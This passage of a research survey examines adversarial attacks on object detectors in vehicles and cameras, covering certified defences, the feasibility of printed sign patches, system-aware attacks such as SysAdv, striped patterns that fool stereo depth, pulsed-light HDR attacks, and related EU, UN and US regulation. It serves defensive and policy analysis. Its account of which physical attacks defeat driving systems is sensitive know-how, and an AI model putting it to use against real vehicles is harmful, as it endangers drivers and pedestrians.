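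Take the left edge of a pedestrian's box, and let ε = σ. Suppose the noisy copies of the clean image put the edge at pixel 300 in the median, with a 16th percentile of 294 and an 84th percentile of 307. No attack within the budget can then push the median outside the range from 294 to 307. The proof for the upper limit goes as follows, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z:

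1. On the clean image, 84% of noisy copies put the edge at 307 or below.
2. An attack moves the centre of the noise by a distance of at most ε. If some outcome had probability P before the attack, its probability afterwards is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − ε/σ). The worst case is an outcome that depends only on position along the direction of the attack, so the problem reduces to a single bell curve that slides sideways by ε.
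3. Here Φ⁻¹(0.84) ≈ 1 and ε/σ = 1, so the probability is still at least Φ(0) = 0.5.
4. At least half of the noisy copies of the attacked image therefore put the edge at 307 or below, and the median can't be higher than 307.

The same argument in the other direction gives the lower limit. For any ε and σ, the median on the attacked image stays between two percentiles of the clean results:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

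The range is narrow when the noisy copies agree and wide when they don't. Smoothing with the mean would give a much weaker guarantee, because a few extreme values can shift a mean a long way. If a coordinate can lie between 0 and 640 and its mean is 320, the limits at ε = σ are 640 × Φ(−1) ≈ 102 and 640 × Φ(1) ≈ 538, even if every copy puts the edge at 320.

A detector's list of boxes varies in length, so Chiang and colleagues must match the boxes from different copies. They group the boxes by class and position in a 3 × 3 grid, then sort each group by location. They treat the class label as a fifth coordinate, which is certified only if its upper and lower limits are the same.

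To certify a whole box, they take the edge positions, within the limits for all four edges, that give the least overlap with the real object. If a 100 × 200 box matches the object exactly and each edge can move by up to 10 pixels, the worst case is an 80 × 180 box inside it. The IoU of that smaller box with the object is 14,400 / 20,000 = 0.72, so the original box is certifiably correct at the usual threshold of 0.5.

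### What median smoothing costs

Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so the limits were roughly the 7th and 93rd percentiles. The table shows average precision on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The certified score is a lower bound that holds under any attack within the budget.

| Detector | Original | Smoothed, no attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
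| YOLOv3 | 48.7 | 31.9 | 4.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3 | 30.5 | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5 | 29.9 | 1.5 |

Smoothing reduced YOLOv3's clean accuracy by a third, even though a separate network removed most of the added noise before detection. Without that network, the clean score was only 9.5 and the certified score 0.4.

The true robustness may be much better than 4.2 suggests. When Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed YOLOv3, its recall fell by only 1.1%, which they take as a sign that the guarantee is loose. But the attack took 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, so a stronger attack might have reduced recall further.

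The budget is also very small. An L2 change of 0.36 can alter one pixel value by 92 of 255 levels, or all 1,228,800 values of a 640 × 640 colour image by less than a tenth of a level each. An L∞ attack with ε = 8 can have an L2 size almost a hundred times as large, and an ordinary patch also far exceeds the budget. The position paper *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security. The mismatch between the changes the proof covers and the likely attacks is one good reason to agree.

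Each image took 2,000 detector passes. At 15 milliseconds per pass, that is 30 seconds.

### ObjectSeeker: a guarantee against patches

ObjectSeeker, the certified defence presented by Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, covers a single patch that hides objects. The patch can contain any pattern, and the defence doesn't need to know its size, shape or position. It works in three steps:

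1. Draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, cover everything on one side and run the detector, then cover the other side and run it again. This takes 120 passes.
2. Run the detector on the uncovered image, and discard a box from step 1 if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from this pass. It is probably a duplicate.
3. Merge the remaining boxes that overlap strongly, and add them to the output.

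Unless the patch crosses every line in both directions, some masks cover it completely. The attacker can't influence the boxes the detector finds in those masked images. The proof then has to show that the attacker can't remove these boxes in step 2.

Suppose a masked image without any patch pixels shows the lower part of a pedestrian, and the detector finds a box there that covers 40% of the pedestrian's full box and nothing outside it. If this box survives step 2, the output covers at least 40% of the pedestrian. If a box from the uncovered image removes it, that box must contain more than 60% of it, and so more than 0.6 × 40% = 24% of the pedestrian. Either way, the output includes a "person" box over at least 24% of the person. For a smaller box b that extends beyond the object's true box g, the general lower bound is

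(0.6 × area of b − area of b outside g) / area of g

An object is certified if this bound is above zero for every allowed patch position. The check needs the true boxes, so researchers use it to evaluate the defence on labelled images. A deployed system runs only the three steps.

The next table gives the percentage of objects certified against one square patch covering 1% of the image, with YOLOR as the detector. DetectorGuard, the earlier defence in the table, uses a certifiably robust classifier to find areas that seem to contain an object, and raises an alarm if the detector predicts no box there. It can't certify class labels, so the figures for both methods are calculated without them.

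| Dataset | Defence | Patch far from object | Patch near object | Patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |
| KITTI (driving) | DetectorGuard | 24.2 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| KITTI (driving) | ObjectSeeker | 82.6 | 49.0 | 10.3 |

ObjectSeeker lowers clean average precision by only about one point. It also doesn't raise alarms, whereas DetectorGuard raised false alarms on 0.2% of clean KITTI images and 5.2% of clean VOC images. At 30 frames per second, even 0.2% would mean a false alarm about every 17 seconds.

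The guarantee is weakest where attackers are most likely to put a patch, on a stop sign or a person's clothes. No camera-based defense can handle some of these cases, since nearly half of the objects in COCO are smaller than the patch, which could hide them completely. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ObjectSeeker lowered the success rate of the ordinary stop-sign patch only from 72.8% to 65.1% and didn't help against the fixed patch on cars.

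The certificate also allows a very inaccurate box, which may touch only a sliver of the pedestrian or cover the whole image. Xiang and colleagues made a stricter version that guarantees an IoU of at least 0.5, but only for patches far from the object. With YOLOR, it certified 48% of VOC objects and 38% of COCO objects, this time with correct labels. Defending against two patches requires pairs of masks, which multiplies the number of passes. In a small test with two half-size patches, the defense certified 5% of objects against patches placed on them.

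### Certificates for segmentation

Smoothing can also certify segmentation, pixel by pixel. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) gives the standard rule. If the model assigns a pixel to the same class in at least a share p of noisy copies, no attack with an L2 size below

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed label. This follows from the second step of the median proof, since r is the distance at which the probability could fall to one half. With σ = 0.25, a pixel that is "road" in 84% of copies has a radius of 0.25, and one that is "road" in 99% has a radius of 0.58. A pixel with no majority class gets no guarantee. To certify many pixels against the same attack, the method sets one minimum share for all of them, and those that fall short remain uncertified. They are likely to include the edges of objects, where small amounts of noise already change the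 label.

A Lipschitz network needs only one pass to certify a label, because its design limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Suppose the output scores can't change by more than the input does, both measured in L2. The gap between two class scores then changes by at most √2 times the size of the attack. If "road" leads the next class by 0.5 at some pixel, an attack smaller than 0.5 / √2 ≈ 0.35 can't change that pixel's label.

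*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) presents its method as the first certified segmentation compatible with real-time use. The paper acknowledges that its networks perform less well than the best smoothed models, so operators still have to choose between a fast certificate and a strong one. The smoothed models are slower because they process many noisy copies of each image, and some even use diffusion models to remove the noise.

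### Can a certified detector keep up with a camera?

The running times in the table are estimates based on published overheads, assuming 15 milliseconds per detector pass. The certified results come from COCO and cover different attacks, so only the two patch defences can be compared with each other.

| Method | Attack covered | Certified result | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | One 1% patch anywhere | 3.0% of objects | 30 ms |
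| ObjectSeeker | One 1% patch anywhere | 18.1% of objects | 1.4 s |
| Median smoothing | L2 change up to 0.36 | 4.2 average precision | 30 s |

DetectorGuard is the only one that meets either deadline, and it protects very few objects. Xiang and colleagues got ObjectSeeker down to 40 milliseconds per image (25 frames per second) by using a third as many lines, smaller images and eight workstation GPUs. The share of VOC objects certified against distant patches stayed at about 58%. Eight GPUs may be acceptable in a server room, but they are a lot to install in a car for one camera.

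Newer work has made smoothing faster, so far mainly for classifiers. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and certifies image classifiers nearly ten times as fast. The same speedup on a detector would still leave median smoothing taking about three seconds per image. *LipSSD* (2026) uses the Lipschitz approach to make a detector more robust, but doesn't provide a certificate. The paper describes formal verification, which checks a network's calculations directly, as not yet applicable to large detectors.

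Xiang and colleagues suggest using ObjectSeeker on recorded video, where taking a second or more per frame may be acceptable, or on only some frames of a live stream. If ObjectSeeker ran on a single Jetson, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 20 metres between protected frames.

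## What can an attacker do to a deployed vehicle or camera system?

To cause harm outside a laboratory, an attacker has to reach the camera or the model, and the error has to last long enough to change what the vehicle or operator does. A drop in mAP doesn't measure the attacker's access or how long the error lasts. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, compare attacks by the capability they require and by how exposed the target is in practice.

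### Getting answers from the model

Querying a passing car is implausible. PRFA, the random-search attack, needed an average of 3,331 queries per image against Faster R-CNN. At 30 images per second, that takes about 111 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.5 kilometres. The attacker would also have to change the camera's image 30 times a second and read the detector's boxes from outside the car. DPAttack often needed six queries or fewer, which takes at most a fifth of a second, but it requires the same access.

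An attacker can do better by querying a cloud service, buying a copy of the product, or building the attack on a surrogate model and putting a physical object in front of the camera.

Cloud services are the easiest to query. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, point out that companies such as Clarifai sell access to vision models that often return confidence scores. The study tests whether attack images survive JPEG compression, evade an automatic detector and escape human notice. It compares three existing attacks with ECLIPSE, a new one that estimates the gradient at a few pixels and blurs the estimate to fill in their neighbours. The attacks tried to make an image classifier label cats as dogs.

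| Attack | Survived JPEG compression | Automatic detection (0.5 = chance, 1 = perfect) | Rated unaltered or slightly altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 0.96 | 8.9% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82.3% |

The paper's conclusion reports an 89% success rate for ECLIPSE after compression, but that figure counts as a success every image that lost less than 0.3 of its confidence. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the confidence in "dog" passes 0.5, so an image could drop to about 0.2 and still count. The table uses the stricter criterion of a loss below 0.05. The 127 people in the survey saw images with half the perturbation budget of the other tests, so the images that fooled people weren't the ones that went through compression.

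ECLIPSE needed a median of 8,125 queries, which would cost about $12 at $1.50 per thousand, the price quoted earlier for Google's service. The cost is evidently a small obstacle, but thousands of similar requests might attract attention.

An attacker who buys a car has plenty of time to test it but can get few outputs from it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that the cars they tested displayed a speed limit only when passing the sign. An owner who can't get into the car's computer therefore gets one output per drive past the sign, and PRFA would take 3,331 drives. Extracting the model or feeding image files to the computer would remove this limit, but the study describes no effective general way to reverse-engineer these closed systems. Without that access, the attacker is left with surrogate models and physical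 objects.

### Printed signs against four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested that route on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs (RP₂, SIB and FTE), using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, and printed the patterns on stop signs and 25 mph signs. They then drove each car past the signs it could recognize. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

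Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two, both on the same car, hid the stop sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. The published transfer rates also didn't predict which attacks would work. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, but failed on every car. The two successes came from RP₂ and SIB, which had published rates of 18.9% and 46.1%.

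The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is generous, because it counts all sales of five brands, one of which they didn't test. They also drove at only 5 mph (8 km/h), for safety. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, so it has many more chances to detect the sign than it would in traffic.

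The researchers then investigated why the attacks failed. They showed each parked car a clean sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and drove the car past the spot where it had stood. Three of the four cars still reacted to the sign, because they had stored its type and position and kept both until they passed that spot. Ordinary object tracking typically drops a hidden object within three seconds.

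### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Suppose a sign is in view for five seconds, the car needs one second to store it, and an attack has an independent 50% chance of working in each second. An attack that hides the sign must work in all five seconds, which has a probability of 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%. An attack that creates a false sign needs to work in only one of them, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%.

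Wang and colleagues used this reasoning to re-score printed stop-sign attacks. They multiplied together the success rates measured at different distances and averaged the result over several speeds and storage times. The transfer columns show averages over six target models.

| Hiding attack | White-box, average frame | White-box, with sign memory | Transfer, average frame | Transfer, with sign memory |
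|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Poor performance at one distance is enough to make an attack fail. The white-box version of RP₂ worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The multiplication probably somewhat overstates how hard hiding is, because it treats neighbouring stretches of road as independent, when a patch that works at 12 metres will often work at 11 too.

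Memory can't fully explain why the cars resisted the attacks. The one car without memory also resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled has it. Wang and colleagues call memory only one potential major factor. Differences between the surrogate models and the manufacturers' private models may matter as much.

The same calculation makes false signs look more dangerous. The version of SIB that creates a stop sign scored 64.2% in the transfer setting, about five times the score of its hiding version. But the tests on the four cars used only hiding attacks, so their good results don't cover this risk. A misread speed limit could persist in the same way. For example, the infrared torch described earlier left almost no correct readings for a car to store in one video.

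### From one frame to the brakes

Most driving systems pass detections through several more stages before the car reacts. Each stage can correct some errors.

| Stage | What it can correct | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker | A few missed or false detections | A long run of misses, or a false object that lasts |
| Sensor fusion | A missing pedestrian or car that radar or lidar measures | A wrong speed limit, which radar and lidar can't read |
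| Planner | A doubtful object, if there is time to wait for confirmation | An obstacle that stays missing or false |
| Brakes | A late detection, if enough road remains | A detection inside the stopping distance |

Trackers commonly require several consecutive detections to start following an object, and several consecutive misses to drop it. Baidu's Apollo driving software requires four detections and six misses. At 20 frames per second, six misses last 0.3 seconds. If an attack hides a sign in 60% of frames at random, the chance that any given six consecutive frames are all misses is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If it hides the sign in 98% of frames, the chance is 89%. Real misses tend to cluster, so long runs are more likely than they would be at random.

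Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how these errors affect whether a vehicle stops at a stop sign. They printed attacked stop signs, filmed them from a roadside angle at distances of 45 to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors found them. They then removed detections at the measured miss rates in a driving simulator that ran a tracker, Apollo's planner and the speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program.

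The five attacks succeeded in about 45% of frames on average, yet the car never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph. Similarly, on an earlier platform presented in *SoK* (2022), the attacks worked at close range, but the tracker had already picked up the sign and the car still stopped.

Much of that 45% came from signs the detectors would have missed without an attack. RP₂ scored 71.2% against YOLOv2, but about 55 of those percentage points came from distances beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 didn't detect the clean sign either. Distance was also a problem in early research. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) argued that such attacks might not matter for vehicles, because printed perturbations failed when the camera moved.

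### Attacks designed for the whole system

That argument doesn't hold against an attacker who plans for the movement. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v² / 2a to stop. At 35 mph (15.6 m/s), hard braking at 6 m/s² takes about 20 metres, so hiding the sign at 10 metres is too late if the car has already begun to brake. The attacker has to remove the sign from the tracker before the car reaches the last point where it could brake in time.

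Wang and colleagues built this into an attack called SysAdv. It optimizes the pattern only for distances between that point and the farthest point at which the model can detect the sign. It also samples small sign sizes more often than large ones, because an approaching car records more frames in which the sign appears small. In the simulator, violations rose from zero to about 70% of runs on average, and to 100% for FTE against YOLOv5 at 35 mph.

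The results also depend on the car's braking and tracker settings. With gentle braking at 3.4 m/s², stopping from 35 mph takes 36 metres, so the car has to track the sign from farther away. At that braking rate, even the original FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving program. Hard braking eliminated these violations but hardly helped against SysAdv, which caused violations in at least 90% of runs whatever the tracker settings.

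The simulated car hit a pedestrian wearing an existing adversarial T-shirt in about 47% of runs, and one wearing the SysAdv version in 82%. With YOLOv5, collisions involving the existing shirt rose sharply with speed, from none at 25 mph to 10% of runs at 30 mph and 60% at 35 mph. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary T-shirt, so some of these collisions may reflect the detectors' own weaknesses. The figure for each speed comes from only ten runs.

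Wu and colleagues later used SysAdv to test their randomized defence in another simulator. With the patch's brightness adjusted partway towards its surroundings, a car with no defence missed more than half of its stops at 40 km/h. But in their outdoor test, the printed patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres. It hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. These later misses would not have affected a car that stored the sign at 15 metres.

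### What other sensors can and can't fix

The stop-sign simulations used only the camera to find the sign. Lidar and radar would help most when an attack hides a pedestrian or car from the camera, because they measure the object's distance directly. The planner still has to resolve conflicts between sensors, and a system that gives little weight to radar echoes that no other sensor confirms might discard the only correct reading.

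Extra cameras are less independent than they seem. In *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues attacked models that merge several camera views into one map of the surroundings. They queried the models to find harmful combinations of blur, colour shift and geometric distortion, and reduced the precision of one model, BEVDet, to zero. The attack altered all the views, which would be hard to do from a roadside, and the test did not measure the effect on driving.

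An attacker can also falsify the information that vehicles share about their surroundings. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), making a car in the next lane appear to be in the victim's path caused the victim to brake on a clear road. Making a stopped car appear to be outside the path delayed braking in four of ten simulated cases, cutting the time to collision from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. The victims used lidar, so these results concern the shared data, not a camera's detector.

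### How far to trust simulated crashes

Researchers run most such end-to-end tests in simulation because of cost and safety, according to a demo listed in USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Demo and Poster Session* (2025). The outcome then depends on the simulated car. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that altered stop signs delayed automatic braking until the car had passed the sign, even though it tested older attacks similar to those that caused no violations in the 2023 study.

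The outcome of an attack also depends on other traffic, especially if the attack causes needless braking. *AETHER* (2026), a simulation study without attacks, compared recorded traffic, which follows its original path whatever the test vehicle does, with simulated drivers who react. With recorded traffic, 39% to 47% of runs ended in a collision, mostly because a recorded car drove into the test vehicle from behind. In 656 paired runs, reactive drivers cut the collisions that weren't the test vehicle's fault from 195 to 9. A false-braking attack would therefore look far more dangerous with recorded traffic than with reactive drivers.

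A summary score can hide whether an attack caused a collision. *AD²* (2026) evaluates attacks with a driving score that multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each violation. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5. A car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian therefore scores 100 × 0.5 = 50, the same as one that stops safely halfway, so collisions need to be counted separately.

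### Confusing a stereo camera with stripes

Some attacks act on the camera or its distance calculation and need no learned pattern, surrogate or queries. A stereo camera finds distance by matching each point in its left image to the same point in its right image. The sideways shift between the two, called disparity, is larger for near objects:

distance = focal length × spacing between the lenses / disparity

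For a stereo camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 0.12 metres apart, an object 12 metres away has a disparity of 7 pixels. If the object's surface carries stripes that repeat every 5 pixels in the image, disparities of 12 and 2 pixels match just as well, and the camera may place the object at 7 or 42 metres.

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue et al., 2026) shows that repeating patterns can make obstacles appear up to 12 metres closer or 20 metres farther away to the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a popular driving framework. In simulations, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle,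 and the system behind it judged part of that vehicle to be too close. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, warns that hard braking endangers following traffic and that ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same error.

A tracker helps little here, because the false distance needs to last only long enough to trigger the brakes. Making a real obstacle appear farther away could be worse, since the car might brake too late, but the reported road test covers only false braking.

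Not every repeating pattern works. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that a plain repeated patch 7 metres away was estimated to be 7.1 metres away, and that an effective patch needed a more carefully designed structure. Success may also depend on the size of the pattern and the matching method. *DoubleStar* (2021) used a similar idea earlier, aiming two bright lights at a stereo camera so that it matched one with the other and reported an obstacle that wasn't there.

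### Pulsed light and HDR cameras

Many cameras combine a short and a long exposure to show bright and dark areas in one picture, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR). In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) disrupted this with a torch flashing 120 times a second. The pulses add different amounts of light to each exposure, so the camera combines images that don't match. The attacker needs a clear line of sight but no knowledge of the camera's software.

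The effect varied widely among the seven cameras in the main comparison. Some produced brighter images, while half of the iPhone 16 Pro's frames were at least 80% darker than under a steady light of the same strength. A third of the frames from a Wyze home security camera were that dark. The comparison with steady light exaggerates the Wyze's darkening, because the steady light had made its picture about six times brighter. Compared with the unlit scene, its median brightness fell by only about 20%. The pulses also made the Wyze switch on its spotlight or infrared mode in all ten trials, which neither steady nor irregularly flashing light did.

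The researchers also tested a comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot, in a parked car with the torch 3 metres away. Its screen showed neither the planned path nor the blocked-path warning that appeared without the attack. They don't attribute this to a particular part of the software, and because the car was parked, the test doesn't show how the system would have driven. In simulation, the effect faded sharply beyond about 10 metres and was slight in daylight. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.7 seconds, so a fixed camera at night is an easier target than a moving car.

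### Surveillance cameras, drones and medical scans

Someone who wants to defeat a surveillance camera can study its position, return many times and often buy the same model of camera. The attack usually prevents an alert but leaves the video intact, as with the patterned car and the Flock camera, so a person who watches the video later can still find what the software missed. The risk is greatest where nobody looks at the footage unless the software raises an alarm.

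Drones see objects from many heights and angles, which makes it harder to design a printed pattern on the ground that fools them, and an attacker can rarely stay close to a drone in flight. A drone that uses stereo vision to avoid obstacles may still react to a striped surface. Rampazzi's warning also covers drones and ground robots, where a wrong distance estimate could cause a sudden manoeuvre or a collision.

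An attacker targeting medical segmentation would need to alter a scan on its way from the scanner to the software, for example through a hospital's network or a cloud service, because there is no public scene like a roadside to tamper with. With that access, the faint perturbations that are hard to use on a street become practical. They could shift the outline of a tumour and mislead a measurement or a radiotherapy plan, unless a clinician notices. The same access might also let the attacker change the final outline directly, without an adversarial example.

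### Malicious incidents

The attacks described here come from researchers' experiments and public demonstrations, and none is a confirmed malicious use of an adversarial example against a deployed vehicle or camera. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a car's records can look the same whether it missed a stop sign because of a sticker or because of glare. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the original images, the software version and preferably the sticker.

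## What do laws and safety standards require?

The main laws and standards for road vehicles set no limit on how often an attack may fool a car's camera. Most require the maker to look for such risks, reduce them and document the result, but they don't mention adversarial examples. The EU's AI Act does, though its requirements don't apply directly to cars.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The Act's strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, which are those used in certain sensitive fields or as safety components of regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 15* covers accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup systems. Paragraph 5 requires them to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to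 adversarial examples or model evasion, defined as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly separates natural robustness, which often concerns data unlike the training data, from robustness to adversarial changes. Fog would therefore fall under paragraph 4 and a printed patch under paragraph 5.

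Article 15 also requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to include the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. Neither article specifies an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum score, so a provider could test a detector against one weak attack and declare a good result. The Commission must encourage benchmarks, which might eventually make such a declaration harder to defend.

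None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products

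The first date would apply to a surveillance system that identifies people by their faces, but software that only detects that a person is present may not count as high-risk.

Article 15 will not apply to ordinary cars on either date. EU countries regulate cars through type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before the maker can sell it. Article 2(2) of the AI Act leaves vehicles under that system, but the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new type-approval rules for AI safety components. Those rules could therefore cover adversarial examples later. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The AI Act treats drones that fall under EU aviation law similarly to cars.

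### UN Regulation 155: a patch as a cybersecurity risk

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), contains the most relevant binding rules for cars now on sale in the EU, the UK and Japan. It applies to any car with an electronic control unit, so it covers driver assistance as well as automated driving.

The maker first needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system. To get it, the maker must show that it has processes for finding, testing and monitoring threats, from a vehicle type's development until the last vehicle of that type is out of use. For each type, the maker must also produce an "exhaustive" risk assessment, add proportionate protections and test them before approval. The vehicle must help detect attacks and supply data for investigating them. The maker must report to the authority at least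 once a year.

An annex lists the threats that every risk assessment must consider. The list doesn't include adversarial examples. The closest entries are interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor. The protections listed for these threats are security controls on remote access and measures against unauthorized access. Neither would stop a printed patch, because the attacker doesn't need access to the car. The part of the annex on tampering with vehicle data has a more useful suggestion, which is to compare data from different sources.

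The list isn't a complete defence for a maker that ignores patches, since the assessment must include "any other relevant risk" and the maker must find other protections if the listed ones are insufficient. The case for including patches in the regulation also seems stronger than the case against. A maker might argue that they fall outside it because the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a patch doesn't touch any component. But the definition also covers the vehicle's functions, and the magnet doesn't alter the car's software either.

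The 2026 proposals to amend Regulation 155 are unlikely to settle the point. Those listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, mostly concern vehicles built in stages, approval procedures and the companies that operate automated fleets. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has called for vehicle testing procedures to account for threats specific to AI.

### The UN rules on automated driving

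In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They cover vehicles that do all the driving, at least in some conditions, and exclude ordinary driver assistance.

The UN rules on automated driving systems come in two versions with a shared technical basis. UN Regulation 185, which isn't in force yet, will bind the countries that apply it, and they will recognize each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect around the end of January 2027. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a partly different group of countries, including the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated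 Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as non-binding until a country writes it into its own law.

Both require the maker to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The maker also needs an audited safety management system, evidence that its simulations and tests are credible, equipment that records safety data, and a process for reporting serious events after sale.

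These summaries refer to cybersecurity only in general terms, if at all, and don't mention adversarial examples, so the duty to deal with patches is at best implied. How strong that duty is depends on how authorities apply the human benchmark. A careful driver would see a pedestrian whatever was printed on their jacket, so a car that missed them would fail a comparison in that scenario. But such events are rare, so they would barely affect a comparison of total collisions per million kilometres. Inside Global Tech reports that regulators will audit whether the maker's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Patch attacks have been published for years, so it would be hard to call one unforeseeable.

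The details are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to make "any cybersecurity threat identified" to a safety-relevant control unit reportable. The earlier wording required the unit to be compromised. The new wording would cover adversarial patches better, because a patch can make a detector miss an object without compromising the computer. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining "end-to-end" systems, in which one model goes directly from sensor data to driving decisions. Such a model may have no separate pedestrian detector to test. GlobalAutoRegs lists reproducibility and accident investigation among the concerns about these systems.

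### The United States

As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems, according to Inside Global Tech. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the general federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets those standards, examined how 81 of them apply to new vehicle designs, including automated ones (*Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment*, NHTSA, 2025).

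The UN vote doesn't change US law by itself. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in the agreement is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of the rules, or to explain in writing why it can't.

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least 31 July 2027. The GlobalAutoRegs summary lists 15 possible chapters, including safety cases and testing methods, but none has cybersecurity in its title. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), which is also voluntary, does advise makers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras and inputs that trigger false detections in machine-learning systems.

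NHTSA can act after a problem appears. Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, whether or not an attack caused them. A patch that made a car miss a stop sign without causing a crash would probably go unreported. Manufacturers must also recall vehicles with safety defects, and a security weakness can lead to a recall before anyone exploits it maliciously. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in 2015 after researchers took remote control of a Jeep.

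### Faults, weaknesses, attacks and AI

Technical standards give makers a method for producing the evidence that regulators want. Four from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divide the problem by cause:

- **ISO 26262** (2018): What happens if the electronics or software malfunction?
- **ISO 21448** (2022): Can the system behave dangerously even though nothing is broken?
- **ISO/SAE 21434** (2021): Who could attack the vehicle, by what route, and with what consequences?
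- **ISO/PAS 8800** (2024): How can a maker show that an AI component is safe enough, from its training data to its use on the road?

Standards such as ISO/SAE 21434 aren't laws, but they matter in vehicle approval. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* notes that the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely to ISO/SAE 21434.

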